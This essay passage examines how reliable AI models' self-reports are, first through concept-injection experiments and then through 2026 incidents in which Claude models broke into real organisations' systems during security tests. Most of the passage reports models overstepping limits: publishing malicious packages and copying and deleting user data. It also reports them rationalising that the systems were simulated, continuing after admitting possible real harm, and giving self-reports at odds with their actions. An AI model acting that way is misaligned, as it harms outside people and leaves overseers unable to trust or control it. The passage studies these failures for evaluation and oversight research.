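A model's denial gives a developer looking for errors very little evidence that there are none. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and a model detects 20 of the injections with no false alarms. It denies an injection in the other 180 trials, and 80 of those denials are wrong. After a denial, the probability that a concept was injected is still 44%, down from 50%.

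A positive report is much more likely to be true in this example, but only because injections are so common. As with false confessions, even a low rate of false alarms matters when real cases are rare. If one answer in 1,000 involved an altered state and the false-alarm rate were 1%, only about 2% of the model's reports would be true. Lindsey's test could not rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, since a model with that rate would have a 37% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials.

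Models can also fail to report states that influence their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting patterns associated with pain into models' activations. The patterns changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still detect them in the activations where the answer formed. Yet the models reported them no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. The models could learn to name the state perfectly, so they had access to the information but did not use it when asked.

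Training can make reports much more reliable. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, named 71.2% of them and gave no false alarms. This could help a developer detect tampering with a model's activations. It would not necessarily help with ordinary errors, because the training examples come from researchers who know what they injected.

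The results for untrained models remain disputed. Shiller (2026) repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, called the evidence "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising models belong to companies that do not let outsiders alter the models' activations. Shiller argues that researchers who can alter them now have to show that those models are different.

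Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that Claude can report a small set of its internal patterns, each linked to a word, when asked what it is thinking about. It is less able to report the rest of its processing. If so, Claude's reports should be most useful when the source of an error is a concept with a name. A rule that Claude follows without having a word for it, such as its method of adding two numbers, would be harder to report.

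Finding faulty categories this way faces a more basic obstacle. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit what the model is doing, whereas a faulty category is part of how the model normally works. Even a perfect detector of unusual states could miss it, and so could a model honestly reporting its own mistakes.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the bread pattern into the activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Claude seems to have checked whether the word matched its earlier internal state, not whether the word was right. A model that judges rhyme by spelling would pass the same check after rhyming "cough" with "though", because it did mean to write "though".

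## Models that took real computers for a simulation

In concept injection, researchers know what a model should report because they inserted the concept themselves. They can also check whether a model correctly classifies its surroundings as real or simulated, because the answer doesn't depend on what the model reports. In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, and two of them described those systems as simulated while doing so.

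The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag", from another machine. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

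Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

| Model | What it did | How it classified the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
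| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target shut down, then stopped | Simulated, and later real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and deleted user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after its task became impossible | Part of the exercise |

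The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of that incident, so most of the evidence concerns the other three.

### How Mythos 5 classified the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

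To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model each output from the incident in isolation. They classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly classified only three outputs that way in its reasoning, or about 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the remaining 27%.

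The fresh instances lacked the relevant fact that Anthropic had told the original model its environment was simulated. Someone who trusts that statement could reasonably see one realistic detail as part of a good simulation. Suppose the statement justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and a real system is twice as likely as a simulated one to produce each output. After one output, the odds still favour a simulation by about 50 to 1. But each further independent output halves them, and after seven in total they favour a real system by 128 to 99.

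The actual outputs were not independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would explain them all. Even so, more than 1,800 actions should have shifted Mythos 5's view at least somewhat towards the truth, but its view shifted away from the truth for most of the run.

Anthropic measured this by cutting off the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The software twice replaced the transcript with a summary to save space. After the second summary, the figure rose to about 40%, which suggests that the answers depended on how the transcript described earlier events as well as on the evidence.

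Most of this error counts as misapplication under the test of asking a fresh instance. Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones, but its context led it to misclassify them. Its argument about the date may be an exception, because the rule itself is faulty. A model that treats any date later than its training data as fake will be wrong on every computer whose clock is correct.

### Questioning the model

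In some answers, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its actions might cause real harm, usually with a hedge such as a 10% chance. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of these cases and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%.

In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner pointed out that it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though the question contained no new evidence about the target. Even if 5% had been right, a model that went ahead at those odds would attack a real system about once in every 20 such situations, so continuing was reckless whether or not the estimate was biased.

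Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believes. Both could be sincere if the model formed a new estimate for each question, but then neither would report a settled belief. In early experiments on self-correction, asking models to review answers they had just given also led them to abandon those answers.

The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic describes the effect as small and takes it as a sign that the model suppressed its concerns when communicating with people. But a promise of secrecy may also imply that there is something to admit.

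### Editing the transcript

Answers to questions are still self-reports, so Anthropic also tested what Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed. It used resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, edit what the model has just seen, and run the model again from there. Researchers can then test whether changing one feature changes the model's actions as well as its words.

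When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the researchers added evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued in about 45% of runs whether the researchers added this evidence, evidence that the systems were fake, or none. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real service or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

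The researchers then added a line stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. The model no longer tried to publish the package by its original route in any run, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

Reminding the model of the exercise's limits also worked, but less often as the model took more turns afterward. Without a reminder, it never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after it had taken one turn, and in 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

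In these experiments, each rerun started from a transcript in which the model was already pursuing its plan, and another Claude model invented the outputs of any further steps. The results are therefore better evidence of how the edits compare with one another than of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way from the start.

### A model that tested its surroundings

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, examined the question more closely. After its target shut down, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real. Some evidence, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet.

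In its reasoning, the research model classified 31% of the evidence from this period as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A fresh instance that saw each item separately classified 66% as real. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic examined only the period when the research model was deliberating. The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns, so it was not a one-off error.

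When questioned, the research model was much more willing to admit fault. It conceded at least some bias in all of its answers, conceded it fully in 60%, and in 28% went on to conclude that the environment was real. However, the questioner had told the model that it was accepting evidence of a simulation and explaining away evidence of reality, and then asked whether this was biased. A model inclined to agree with criticism would have given much the same answers.

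The model also often failed to do what it said it should. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans.

In the incident, the research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might never have stopped if the same reasoning kept it going each time.

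The real name did matter, because no run stopped when the researchers replaced it with a fictional one. When they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, every run stopped. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every run, within four turns of finding its target missing.

### A model that knew its target was real

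Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but attacked it anyway because it assumed the site was part of the exercise. The site was reachable from the exercise network, and its name nearly matched the fictional company's. When questioned later, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of cases that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the system.

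To find out which belief mattered, Anthropic edited the transcript as it had for Mythos 5. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 went on to use the real company's system.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data (%) | Took more intrusive action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 20.8 | 2.1 |
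| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0 | 0 |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already accepted that. Evidence that the model lacked permission greatly reduced its attacks, so its actions depended on whether it classified the company as part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7 rarely examined that classification unprompted, and its reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model answered every time that it did not. It evidently had an adequate concept of permission but had not applied it. The mistake emerged only when the model was asked where the permission had come from. A simple request to check its answer might have missed it, because the model usually replied at first that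 it had permission.

### Looking for unspoken doubts

If Mythos 5 privately represented the internet as real while calling it simulated, its activations might show this. Anthropic checked with two tools. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word, and a natural language autoencoder turns activations into short written descriptions.

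In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions were consistent with this. Of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had descriptions in which something was called real.

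Anthropic has good reason to consider these results inconclusive. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details, and the word "real" in them is ambiguous. When the model reached what it called a simulated payment page, the autoencoder's description referred to a real payment page, which might mean only that the page had loaded and worked. It is also hard to tell whether 19% is high without knowing how often the word appears in these descriptions when a model has no doubts.

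Of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the autoencoder also consistently described 103 (4%) as rationalisations. But those answers contained arguments for continuing, so the tool may simply have described the text. The same caveat applies to the research model. Researchers found such descriptions for 10 of its 210 answers that justified continuing and no reliable sign of them when it had agreed to stop, but an answer that agrees to stop contains no such argument to describe.

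### Mistake, bias or indifference

The kindest interpretation is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. Anthropic had given it false information, realistic details are common in security exercises, and the researchers found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It usually stopped when it read a plain statement that the system was real. But this interpretation doesn't easily explain why ambiguous evidence changed what the model said much more than what it did.

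Indifference to whether the system was real would explain that result. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way. It also never tested its surroundings systematically. But none of the five remarks came when it was considering a harmful step. A wholly indifferent model would also have ignored the plain statement and had no reason to look for a simulated place to publish the package.

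Biased reasoning explains more of the evidence. The model could finish its task without doing wrong only if the environment was simulated, and nearly all its errors supported that conclusion. A separate incident in July 2026 also supports this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project.

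In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that situation and asked models whether the person was real. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from the replies, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. Some replies cited the person's use of AI coding tools, which is common among real developers. Others argued circularly that, because the exercise had to be solvable and this attack was the only route left, its target must belong to the exercise.

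In a few replies, models treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of an especially good simulation. This is a "no-lose investigation" of the kind Titelbaum described, because even evidence that the computer is real counts in favour of a simulation. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain these arguments.

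Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often continued its attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models did this at least sometimes. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the person was real, the mismatch between answers and actions almost disappeared for three of the models but remained for Mythos 5.

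A bias towards finishing the task may have caused Mythos 5 to misapply its concept of a simulation, so bias and misapplication are compatible explanations. A hidden motive may not be needed to explain the behavior, because after hundreds of actions that assumed a simulation, another such action may be the most probable continuation of the text. The scope reminders were short-lived, which supports this explanation. But it does not account for the recklessness, because Mythos 5 also went ahead in cases where it had just written that the target might be real.

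The argument that the computers are simulated can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because the model's actions look harmless if they affect nothing real.

### Where the bias may have come from

Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that classifies its environment as simulated during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may lead its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This habit would resemble KataGo's method of judging groups of stones, which failed on rare shapes.

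In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was a simulation. Many of these episodes involved faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation, but it also inferred that anything was acceptable there.

The training data do not show that this caused the incident. The behaviour became less common over the course of Mythos 5's training, which is evidence against training having steadily rewarded it. In the group of tasks where it was most common, Claude Opus 5 also did it more often late in training than Mythos 5 did, yet Opus 5 behaved better in later tests. Anthropic found no single root cause.

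The evidence about what reduces the bias is better. Anthropic had prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more tasks of this kind. Its average score was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

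### Testing newer models

In a recreated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Every model that caused severe harm had described at least part of the situation as fake.

Tests of whether a model mistakes real computers for simulated ones are hard to interpret. Researchers cannot let a model attack real systems, so the tests have to use simulated ones. A model that says "this is a simulation" is then correct, and the researchers have to judge whether its reasons would have misled it on a real system.

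A low rate of harmful behavior in tests is also ambiguous. In a broader set of simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models much more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct. They may have become more careful in general, or only when they classify a situation as a test.

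### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mostly to blame. It said the models had acted as they did because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. The evidence for that belief was mainly statements in the models' reasoning.

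By August 31, the company was less sure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as two likely failures of the models themselves, though it still partly blamed the set-up. It advised testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). Unlike a claim, an instruction still applies once the model finds that it does have access.

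The September assessment withdrew the original diagnosis. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A reasoning trace can leave out what influenced a decision, and here the stated belief was also the model's excuse for continuing. The July report had described Mythos 5 recognising the real internet and then arguing itself out of that conclusion, which was a warning sign. But only the comparison with fresh instances and the edited transcripts showed how one-sided the model's reading of the evidence was and how little its actions depended on that reading.

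The revised diagnosis is better supported, but it still relies heavily on AI models. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 and the research model classified the evidence, and other models graded most of the answers and actions. Anthropic could not check all the grades by hand and trusts comparisons between conditions more than the exact percentages. It also still trusts evidence from the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than evidence from resampling or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience with the first two.

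An outside investigation could test these judgements. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had not published a report on the incidents by early December 2026, and its autumn publications about Anthropic covered other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can already use the published Mythos 5 transcript to check how Anthropic interpreted the model's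 reasoning, but not what Anthropic found in the model's activations.
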